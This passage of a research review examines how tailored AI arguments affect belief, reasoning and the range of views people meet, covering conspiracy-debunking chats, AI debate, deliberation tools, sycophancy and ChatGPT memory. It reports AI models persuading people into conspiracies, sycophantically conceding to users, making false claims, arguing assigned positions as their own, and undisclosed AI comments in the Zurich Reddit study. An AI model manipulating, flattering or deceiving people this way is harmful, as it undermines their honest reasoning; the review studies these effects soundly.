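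Most of these theories were false, so a fall in belief was probably a gain in accuracy. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and the other as misleading. Some participants had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. The AI did not significantly reduce their belief in it, but there were too few of them for a reliable estimate. The researchers did not test whether participants could explain the evidence afterwards or evaluate a new theory better. Belief in 15 other conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points on average, which could reflect better reasoning or just a general distrust of such theories.

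*Science*, which published the paper, has since issued Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. It says that the paper and the published analysis had applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and the journal was still evaluating them. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The exact figures may change a little, but the main finding looks sound.

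These studies did not vary tailoring, because nobody received a generic case against their theory.

### Facts or fit?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) followed up in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered. The first of their two new studies had 1,290 participants. The table gives the average fall in belief for the main versions of the conversation.

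| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| The AI gives shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning was clearly less effective than the standard one. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so some of the other changes may have had smaller effects.

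In the second study, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after a chat about something else. A single message that answered the person's reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points. It had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%), so most of the effect did not depend on dialogue.

Costello and colleagues conclude that relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence was mainly responsible for the AI's effect. That is a reasonable reading, but the results don't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of fitting them to the person. When the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and reasoning, it also largely stopped rebutting the participant's own claims. Their analysis of the conversations combines contradicting evidence and answers to the person's specific points into a single factor, which was 1.9 standard deviations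 lower in the version without facts.

The results for the shorter replies weakly suggest that the number of claims was not decisive. These replies contained about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. On political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, so eight or nine fewer claims should have reduced persuasion by about 2.5 points. Instead, the shorter version was an estimated 2.7 points more effective, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. Perhaps the AI kept the claims that answered the person's reasons and dropped the rest.

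The researchers did not find that participants who had already heard many counterarguments were harder to persuade. They should have been if only new facts mattered, so this hints that tailoring matters too. Those participants may have heard only generic rebuttals that didn't address their own reasons, but the AI may also have given them better facts than their friends had.

Other evidence that relevance matters concerns the argument's topic more than its reader. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes an analysis by Stasielowicz in which interventions worked better when their arguments addressed the specific belief being measured, which a generic rebuttal can also do. For example, countering myths about vaccines reduced conspiracy beliefs about vaccines.

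Researchers could use mismatched texts as a control here too, to separate the effect of a rebuttal's facts from the effect of tailoring it to the reader. They would swap the rebuttals written for two people who believe the same theory for different reasons. For example, if one person thinks the Moon landings were faked because the flag seems to wave, and another because no stars appear in the photographs, each would receive the rebuttal written for the other.

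### One adviser or two

AI can persuade people to adopt false beliefs or to abandon them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without safety restrictions raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had very similar effects. People also rated the AI more positively when it argued for the conspiracy. GPT-4o was much less able to raise belief when told to use only accurate information, and a later corrective conversation reversed the false beliefs it had created. These experiments also did not vary whether the arguments were tailored.

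A reader who hears from only one AI depends on it to argue for the truth. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding a second AI to argue the opposing side would help. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks, and reported their confidence before and after talking to the AI.

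In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and participants could question both. In the other condition, one copy argued for a randomly chosen answer, which was wrong about half the time. The copies in both conditions could cite reference sources. Each condition had 448 sessions.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two AIs debating | 63% | 70% |
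| One AI, all sessions | 61% | 60% |
| One AI, arguing for the true answer | 62% | 84% |
| One AI, arguing for the false answer | 61% | 37% |

The last two rows combine results that the researchers report separately for people who initially agreed or disagreed with the AI. The same kind of adviser moved people a long way towards the truth or away from it, depending on which side it was assigned, so a change of mind is little evidence of accuracy.

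Debate led to more accurate final judgments overall than the single adviser did. The gap was about 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views, but 4.7 points and not statistically significant among sceptics. The 896 sessions came from 68 people, so they are less informative than sessions with 896 separate participants would be.

Calibration was also better after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after advice from a single AI (lower is better). People who heard from one AI would have scored better by stating 50% confidence every time. Both groups tended to be overconfident.

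How much a debate would help in practice depends on how often a single adviser is right. If the figures in the table held for other advisers, a single adviser that argued for the true answer more than about 70% of the time would lead to more correct judgments than a debate. Most chatbots probably do better than that on simple factual questions, but one that a campaign has instructed to win votes may not, especially since chatbots often become less accurate when developers make them more persuasive.

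Rahman and colleagues did not vary whether the AI tailored its arguments to human participants. But tailoring would increase the risk of misleading people if it made a single adviser more convincing without making it right more often.

### Finding reasons and remembering them

People who understand an issue should be able to make their own arguments as well as judge claims. Pitre and Luther (2024) tested ArguMentor, a tool meant to help with this. It highlights the claims in an opinion article and shows an AI-written counterargument next to each one. It can also answer questions, explain terms and debate with the reader.

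The researchers had 24 people read one article without the tool and another with it. After each, participants put the article away and wrote down as many claims and counterarguments as they could. With the tool, they listed on average 170% more claims and 150% more counterarguments. They also answered 78% of reasoning questions correctly, compared with 60% without it. Three expert debaters then compared 48 pairs of counterarguments. They agreed unanimously on 35 pairs, and in 71% of those they preferred the counterargument written after using the tool.

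Everyone read the article without the tool first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Participants may also have remembered some of the AI's counterarguments, which they had just seen, although the researchers report that people usually added their own details and ideas. The AI tailored its counterarguments to the article rather than to each reader, and the study did not compare tailored counterarguments with generic ones.

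Whether people think before or after they get help may also matter. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people act as city councillors. In the scenario, a company that had contaminated the water supply offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some biased or irrelevant, and wrote an essay explaining whether to accept the offer.

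They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to documents and assessments of how trustworthy they were, and lost points for errors, fabrications and repetition. The researchers also calculated a "myside bias" score:

myside bias = |arguments for − arguments against|

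An essay with four arguments for the deal and one against scores 3, and a balanced essay scores 0. Finally, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember.

| Chatbot access | Essay score (10 min) | Essay score (30 min) | Documents recalled (30 min) | Myside bias (30 min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 | 4.41 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 | 3.42 |
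| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 | 3.34 |
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 | 3.79 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but no difference in essay scores between individual groups was statistically significant. The evidence that memory suffered is somewhat stronger, since people who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less than those who never had it. But they did about as well as the others on a true-or-false comprehension test.

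Getting the chatbot late seems to have helped people see the other side. People in this group gave about as many arguments as those without the chatbot, but their arguments were more balanced. Eight of the 48 had written only arguments against the deal, then added some in favour that also appeared in the chatbot's answers. People who had the chatbot throughout had a low bias score, but this is less impressive because they gave fewer arguments, which leaves less room for imbalance.

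Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so asking people whether an AI helped them think is a poor substitute for testing them. The chatbot answered questions about the documents but did not argue for a side, and Zhi and colleagues did not vary tailoring. Still, their results suggest that the baker might do better to read the council's plan and write down her own objections before she opens a chatbot, if she has time.

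### Arguing back

People can also reason by raising objections and seeing how well the other side answers them, but they may do less of this with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote every reply and argued against the participant's view.

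Participants argued less and changed their minds more when they thought they were facing an AI. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many thought it couldn't hold a real opinion or that its position was fixed. Tomaino's explanation is that participants saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind, and so argued back less to defend their own views than they would have against a person. The studies varied whether participants believed they were facing an AI or a person, but didn't vary the tailoring.

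The label doesn't always seem to matter this much. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human. People who have already collected evidence for a theory may defend it no matter who challenges it, whereas few people have arguments ready for morning exercise.

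If Tomaino is right, people's silence could also make tailoring worse. A baker who sees no point in arguing with a chatbot may never mention that her flour arrives at ten. The chatbot then can't address the problem, and she can't find out whether there is a good answer to it.

Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, propose that AI should draw out such objections instead of trying to win people over. The name plays on "stochastic parrots", a critical term for language models that predict likely words without understanding them. A reasonable parrot would still be a language model, but it would give arguments relevant to the situation, support its claims with evidence and keep the discussion open. The researchers sketch a conversation with four of them:

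- the Socratic parrot questions the user's starting assumptions
- the Cynical parrot rebuts the user's position and arguments
- the Eclectic parrot suggests other perspectives
- the Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies and weak reasoning

The parrots can also challenge one another. In the paper's example, a child asks how to convince her parents that she needs a new smartphone. ChatGPT normally lists tactics, such as stressing the practical benefits and choosing the right moment. When the researchers instructed it to play the four parrots, it first asked why she needed the phone. She said her friends all had new ones and hers was a bit old, and the Cynical parrot questioned whether wanting to fit in was a good enough reason.

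This is a form of tailoring, since the questions depend on what users say, but its purpose is to make them examine their reasons. A parrot might ask the baker how many of her Saturday customers come by car. She could then discover that her fear was exaggerated, or come back with figures that strengthened it.

In the same example, the Eclectic parrot went on to suggest that a phone's usefulness for school might make "a stronger case" to the parents. This could help the child justify something she had already decided to want without helping her decide more carefully. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* is a position paper with sample dialogues and no user tests, so it can't show whether the parrots would improve people's thinking. Argyle and colleagues' motivational interview, which also asked questions instead of giving arguments, was often their weakest method of changing attitudes. That result doesn't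 count against the parrots, which would succeed if people reasoned better afterwards, even if they kept their original view.

### When tailoring itself varies

Among these studies of belief, reasoning and decisions, only *Annie, Are You Okay?* varied tailoring on its own. Its 240 participants ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. In every group, the AI knew the person's initial ranking and reasons, and it used the same evidence about the companies. For half of the participants, it also linked its arguments to their age, work, income, household and values. For example, if someone was supporting a family, it might connect that to a stock's risk.

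With these links to their lives, 59% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35% without them. Rankings also moved further towards the AI's with the links. People noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but didn't rate the AI as any more correct, intelligent or trustworthy. Matching the AI's style to the person's personality had no clear effect.

This effect is larger than most experiments on tailoring have found, but it didn't appear on every measure. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and the gap between their ratings of the AI's first and last choices widened by about 27 points in the AI's favour, with or without the links. So tailoring changed how people ranked the companies but not, on this measure, how strongly they moved towards the AI's view.

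The study did not measure comprehension, and it could not measure accuracy because the researchers had chosen companies with no single correct ranking. They also assigned the AI's ranking in advance, without regard to the participant, so the tailoring was not used to help people find the ranking that suited their own circumstances, as it could have been in principle. The AI argued for the assigned ranking as its own judgment, and people who moved towards it were accepting an arbitrary answer that the AI had made sound personally relevant.

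Tailoring might do more for understanding if an AI used it to explain instead of persuade. The AI would start from what a learner already knows and correct her particular mistakes. If the baker wrongly believes the closure would last all weekend, the explanation should begin there, but a resident who has read the plan could skip that point. Yazan and colleagues' assistant instead used analogies from people's work and hobbies, without adapting to what they did or didn't understand. Their experiment measured confidence and decisions, so it doesn't show whether the analogies made anything clearer.

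Explanations can also affect understanding and influence differently. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites earlier research in which explanations improved people's understanding without changing how much they relied on an AI. It also cites a study in which explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, right or wrong.

Researchers could test this directly by first asking people what they know about the closure. They would then randomly give each person an explanation fitted to their own answers, one fitted to somebody else's, or a generic one, all with the same number of facts. A week later, they could ask new questions, have participants state the best case on each side, and record how confident they were in each answer. The fitted explanation would have succeeded if the baker did better on those tests, whether or not she had come to support the closure.

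## Does tailoring widen or narrow the views a reader meets?

A resident can understand the Saturday closure well and still know only the reasons that concern her. Tailoring could broaden her view, because people may consider an unfamiliar position when somebody puts it in terms they care about. Feinberg and Willer's patriotic case for same-sex marriage had this effect on some conservatives, and the Moral Debater's creators hoped that arguments built on the values of both sides could bring opponents closer. But a chatbot given the baker's opinion can also keep repeating it to her.

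The answer also depends on whose range of views is at stake. Variety within one reader's answers is the number of different reasons that person meets. Variety across readers is the number of different reasons that reach a whole group. Suppose three residents ask a chatbot why the high street should close to cars on Saturdays:

| | Generic argument | Tailored arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Trade, road safety, clean air | Trade, early deliveries |
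| Grandfather | Trade, road safety, clean air | The old market, a place to meet |
| Young father | Trade, road safety, clean air | Road safety, room to play |
| Reasons each reader meets | 3 | 2 |
| Different reasons across all readers | 3 | 6 |

In this example, tailoring doubles the variety of reasons across readers but reduces the variety each reader hears. The baker and the grandfather might both come to support the closure without hearing any of the same reasons, which would make it harder for them to discuss it.

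The reverse can also happen. Suppose each of the three residents had been hearing two reasons from friends, with no overlap between residents, and all three then switched to a chatbot that gave everyone the same four reasons in different words. Each resident would meet four reasons instead of two, but the total across the town would fall from six to four.

All these reasons also support the closure. A reader could meet every one of them and still not know why anyone opposes it.

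### Adding arguments that nobody has raised

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested ArgumentBot, a chatbot designed only to add variety to a discussion. Groups of four or five people in the UK spent ten minutes discussing online whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, ArgumentBot compared the conversation with this list, picked a missing argument at random and posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered".

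The first experiment had 1,786 participants and the second had 2,611. ArgumentBot appeared under the name Alex, either as an ordinary participant or as a moderator, and in the second experiment some groups learned that Alex was an AI. The table shows how many different arguments the people in each group made, leaving out the bot's messages.

| How the bot appeared | First experiment | Second experiment |
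|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| AI participant | – | 16.4 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| AI moderator | – | 16.6 |

Groups with a moderator bot made about 8% to 13% more arguments than groups without one. When the bot posed as a participant, the gain in arguments per person was significant in the first experiment but not in the second. Disclosing that the moderator was an AI did not significantly change the number of arguments, and groups told this still made significantly more than groups with no bot.

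The increase was one or two arguments per group, and the bot had suggested three, so people may simply have taken up some of its suggestions. In at least one conversation, though, a suggestion about rare symptoms led someone to a related point about the size of AI's databases.

Participants noticed the new arguments but didn't think the discussion covered a wider range of viewpoints. In the second experiment, they also felt that people had a less equal chance to contribute, and most versions of the bot made the discussion seem less representative. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot may have felt like an intrusion because it chose arguments at random, regardless of what people were discussing. Tailoring might help if, for instance, the bot waited until the baker mentioned deliveries before raising the needs of shoppers who can't walk far.

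ArgumentBot adapted to what a discussion lacked and had no profiles of the participants. Every group's bot drew on the same list, which contained only mainstream and expert arguments. If many forums used a bot like this, each discussion could include a wider range of arguments, but discussions could also become more alike, and fringe views would gain no exposure.

### Helping opponents listen

A wider range of arguments does little good if people ignore the ones they dislike. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tried to change how opponents word their messages to each other without changing the content. They recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, one person had a GPT-3 assistant that offered three new versions of certain messages before they were sent: one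 that restated the other person's point, one that acknowledged their right to hold it, and one that was more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it or keep the original.

People accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. Their partners rated the quality of the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, and were 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' views in general. The effect on willingness to respect opponents' views was about 6 points among pairs who chatted long enough to get all four planned suggestions.

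As intended, the assistant had no detectable effect on the topics people discussed or on their views about guns, which means that nobody met a wider range of arguments. People became more willing to hear the arguments they did meet, but Argyle and colleagues found no sign of this greater willingness when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

Rephrasing can also change a message's meaning. Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, had people in India and the United States write comments on homophobic and Islamophobic threads, some with a language model's help. Other people judged the AI-assisted comments more constructive. The writers usually felt that the AI had conveyed their point, but it often distorted their views, especially when their position lay somewhere between the extremes. If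 many people used such a tool, some of the more unusual views could disappear from a debate even if everyone still took part.

### One statement for a whole group

Instead of writing a different argument for each reader, an AI can look for a single text that suits all of them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested such a system, known as the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in experiments with 5,734 people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

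1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule for ranked ballots combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. People criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

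The reward model is used in a similar way to Hackenburg and colleagues' model, but it predicts agreement with a statement instead of a change of opinion, and no single reader decides the result. In the high street example, the winning draft might support a trial closure that starts after the morning deliveries. That draft might beat every other draft in a head-to-head vote even if it is nobody's first choice.

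Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The groups also became less divided, which did not happen in discussions without a mediator.

These statements can widen what each person reads, because they include points from people who disagree. In the first drafts, minority opinions carried weight in proportion to the number of people who held them, and after the round of criticism they carried more. But human mediators included the minority's position about as well, so the AI's advantage must come from something else, perhaps clarity or speed.

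Across the group, though, views became more alike. That is welcome if people had misunderstood one another, but less so if they gave up a good objection to reach agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Volpe argues that Habermas, after whom the system is named, did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

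### Different readers, similar arguments

In the example with the three residents, tailoring increased variety across readers because the chatbot had six good reasons to draw on and gave each person different ones. Language models may draw on fewer.

One way to get more varied arguments is to have a model write from several viewpoints. In *Debate-to-Write*, Hu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 invent personas for each topic and choose three. To argue against free entry to museums, for example, it chose a historical preservationist, a local community representative and an education specialist. Copies of the model played these characters and debated a critic who took the other side. The model then turned their discussion into a plan and wrote the essay.

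The researchers generated seven essays on each of 64 topics and measured how much their viewpoints overlapped. The overlap score was 70.7 with the full method, 71.7 without personas and 73.8 when GPT-3.5 wrote each essay directly. These differences are small, and the personas account for only about a third of the reduction in overlap. All three sample sets of personas for the museum topic included someone who feared that museums would lose money. However, three judges ranked the method's essays first for overall quality in 67% of cases, allowing ties, compared with 37% for essays written directly.

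In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared the variety of arguments from newer models with that of human writers. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in The New York Times, and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the magazine Boston Review. Five models from different companies wrote essays on the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged whether it substantially overlapped with others in the same debate.

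A debate with more essays offers more chances of overlap, so the researchers calculated how often an argument would be unique in a random sample of m essays:

chance of being unique = C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, d is the number of other arguments that overlap with this one, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose nine people write essays, the sample size is five, and one other writer makes the same argument as the baker. Her argument scores C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70 = 0.5, because the other writer has an even chance of being in the sample with her.

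By this measure, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments in the newspaper debates were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the magazine forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification or argued that standards of hygiene differ between cultures.

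The human figures probably overstate how varied ordinary people's arguments are. The newspaper invited its writers, and an editor putting together a debate has good reason to choose people who disagree. Even so, 3.4% is very low for models from five competing companies.

Kim and colleagues then asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. The share of unique arguments rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made, and many of the arguments it added matched none in the human essays. Asking for variety works better for common arguments than for unusual ones. Together, the five models produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made.

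In another test, which comes closer to tailoring, the researchers gave the models a human writer's main argument, a short biography and a description of the writer's tone, and had them write an essay from that person's perspective. For 16 debates in which several people had shared a main argument, they counted how many of the supporting reasons were unique.

| Source of the essays | Unique supporting reasons |
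|---|---|
| Human writers | 41.0% |
| Models given only the question | 9.1% |
| Models asked for varied essays | 22.9% |
| One model given different writers' profiles | 18.4% |
| Five models given the same writer's profile | 6.8% |

The profiles doubled the variety of reasons, which supports the view that tailoring widens the range across readers. But the models still produced much less variety than human writers, and the profiles described the supposed author of each essay, not its reader. Tailored chatbot arguments might give a town's residents more reasons than generic ones did, but fewer than the residents would hear from one another.

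Using a reward model to choose among drafts could reduce variety further. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models trained on human preferences, and all tended to favour essays with common arguments over those with unique ones. A reward model that predicts changes of opinion might behave differently, and common arguments may be common because they are good. But a developer who always sends the highest-scoring reply could end up removing the unusual reasons that a profile was meant to bring out.

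### How readers narrow their own answers

People can get a one-sided picture from a chatbot through the questions they ask, even if it has no profile of them. Psychologists call the preference for information that fits one's existing views selective exposure. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, measured it in 115 Americans who researched a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and wrote a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a GPT-4 chatbot, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced collection of documents.

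The researchers took the percentage of each person's queries that favoured their own view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. Someone who made four queries, two favouring their view, one against it and one neutral, would score 50 − 25 = 25. The average was 1.5 for the search engine, 15.0 for the chatbot and 16.2 for the chatbot with links. People wrote longer and more opinionated queries to the chatbot. The baker might type "Saturday closure high street" into a search engine but ask a chatbot why the council wants to ruin small shops.

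This had little effect on the essays, which were equally one-sided in all three groups, and people's stated attitudes hardly changed. The chatbot's neutral instructions and balanced sources may have offset the slanted questions. But when participants read two new articles afterwards, those who had used a chatbot more strongly preferred the article on their own side.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave 148 other people a chatbot biased towards or against their existing view. They compared this group with the 75 who had used the neutral chatbots in the first experiment.

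| | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of queries towards own view | 42.9 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
| Tilt of essay towards own view | 51.7 | 34.8 | 15.6 |

The agreeing chatbot tailored its stance to the user, and people responded by asking for more information that supported their views. People who used the opposing chatbot did not ask significantly more balanced questions than those who used the neutral one. Their essays were more balanced, but the difference was only borderline significant. So an AI that challenges people may affect what they write more than what they look for. Sharma and colleagues tested only a single short session, and any narrowing could grow or fade over months of use.

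### Does a profile make an AI more agreeable?

The agreeing chatbot followed instructions to take the user's side. Language models can also agree with or flatter users without being told to, at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called sycophancy. A profile of the user could make this worse by helping the model predict what that person wants to hear.

Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models with and without a description of an invented user's demographics, abilities and personality (*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*). The models got no instructions on how to use the description. An AI judge compared each pair of replies, so a result of 50% means the description made no difference.

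When models had the description, their replies to requests for personal advice offered more emotional support in 66% of comparisons. But the replies were more accepting of how the user had framed the problem in only 27%, meaning that they were more likely to question the user's assumptions. For example, if the baker asked how to survive the loss of her Saturday trade, the reply might include a question about whether she would really lose it.

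In debates, by contrast, the description made the models more open to the user's position. The models first argued for a position, and the user then said only "I strongly agree with your argument" or "I strongly disagree with your argument". When the models had a description of the user, their replies were more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons. In the one model the researchers checked, adding neutral text of a similar kind had no such effect, but demographics alone did. The models were conceding to users who had offered no reasons, so these users would have seen less of the opposing case.

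Kelley and Riedl suggest that a model acts as an adviser in the first situation and as a peer in the second, and that information about the user strengthens whichever role it takes. That fits the results, but the tasks differed in other ways. On questions about whether the user had behaved badly, for example, the description made the model's replies more supportive but didn't change how it assigned blame.

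The researchers also had one model defend its position through ten rounds of objections. Giving it a description of its opponent did not make it abandon the position significantly more often. It gave up the position more often when the opponent's objections also included invented personal experiences, but those objections may simply have been more persuasive. Because the users were simulated and an AI judged the replies, it is unclear whether real people would notice these differences or hear a narrower range of views as a result.

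### What ChatGPT stores without a request

Many people have a profile of this kind without having written one. ChatGPT's memory feature saves details from conversations and uses them in later ones. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the histories of 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it to researchers. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories.

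Only 4% of the memories followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without being asked, which OpenAI's policy allows for information that may be useful later. The researchers could have missed requests that were worded differently, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

About 28% of the memories contained personal data as defined by European privacy law, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's goals, beliefs or fears. One example was a note that someone feared failure, particularly in major career decisions. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o classified the memories. Most of the memories (84%) were based directly on what the user had said. Users can view and delete the memories.

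Dash and colleagues warn that constantly adapting to a person's stated beliefs could trap them in a "conversational filter bubble". They studied what ChatGPT stores and didn't test how its answers change, so this remains a possibility. The baker might mention once, while asking for help with a letter, that she dreads the closure. If ChatGPT saves that, it could shape every later answer about the high street, including answers to questions she meant to be neutral.

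Memory could also widen the range of views a reader meets. A chatbot with a record of the arguments the baker has already heard could offer her new ones, as ArgumentBot did for groups. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could turn memory on or off at random for a few months, then count how many different reasons each person met on both sides of an issue, and how many all the participants met in total.

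## When is a tailored argument manipulative, and what rules apply?

A chatbot that remembers the baker's dread of the closure could use it to address her worry or to frighten her. Both replies would be tailored and might change her mind. So neither the chatbot's use of her profile nor the size of its effect on her views shows whether it manipulated her.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, look at how the influence works instead. In their terms, an AI persuades rationally when it gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Its output is manipulative when it meets three conditions:

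- it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences
- it works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information
- it is likely to subvert or degrade the person's own decision-making

Simon (2026) draws a similar line in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, saying that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject.

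On this view, manipulation is wrong in itself, even if the person ends up better off. Rational persuasion can still turn out badly, for example if it leads someone to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing about an allergy. Real conversations often mix the two, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence about exercise and also shames a client about their body.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden or deliberate. Daniel Susser and colleagues define it as intentionally and covertly exploiting weaknesses in someone's decision-making, while Michael Klenk argues that some manipulation is not covert. A relative who openly uses guilt to get their way seems to be an example. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition requires neither secrecy nor intent, which makes it easier to apply to AI because nobody has to settle whether a language model intends anything.

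### Four ways to tailor the case for the closure

Suppose the baker tells a chatbot that she fears losing customers, and it addresses that fear in its argument. El-Sayed and colleagues would see nothing wrong with this. They rank tailoring as the least risky of the six mechanisms of AI persuasion they examine, and suggest that fitting rational arguments to a person can even be a duty. An argument in technical language that the reader can't follow wouldn't count as rational persuasion. Like van Eemeren and Houtlosser, they treat adapting to an audience as part of arguing well.

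However, choosing reasons for a reader also means leaving others out. El-Sayed and colleagues list this cherry-picking under a mechanism they rank as an intermediate risk, one level above tailoring. For example, the chatbot might have figures from a similar town where more people visited the high street but bakeries sold less. If it mentions only the visitors, it misleads the baker even though everything it tells her is true and relevant to her.

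In the second case, a campaign works out from the baker's old social media posts that she is behind on her rent. It then sends her a message about customers and deliveries without revealing why it chose those topics. The wording could be identical to the chatbot's honest reply, so the message might not be manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which is based on the output.

The argument against hidden profiling is that it takes away her chance to discount the message. Readers of a generic leaflet can assume that it opens with what the campaign considers its best general reason. If the campaign used a profile to match the opening to her weak spots, she can infer little from it about the merits of the closure. If she had known about the profile, she might have asked what the campaign was telling everyone else. This objection is strong when the message looks like one the whole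 town received, but weaker in a chat where she has just described her worries and can see that the reply responds to them.

In the third case, the campaign learns that the grandfather has been anxious since a fall and sends him vivid stories about pensioners hit by cars. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that tailoring can make manipulation more effective, since fearmongering may work better on anxious people. But they accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. If the high street is dangerous, a sober account of the accidents gives him a reason to support the closure. The stories become manipulative if they exaggerate a small risk, or if the campaign chose them because he finds it hard to think calmly about falling.

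In the fourth and clearest case, a chatbot tells the baker that the council has promised to compensate shops, when it has made no such promise. Disclosing the profile wouldn't help, because the reason it gives is false. Intent matters more here than in the other cases. Many of the false claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments seemed to be a side effect of making so many claims. A definition that requires intent might excuse those errors, but El-Sayed and colleagues' definition might not.

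### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich combined hidden profiling with false claims in an experiment on ChangeMyView, the forum where Hua and Wang had found their training data. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies to people who didn't know they were in a study. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments.

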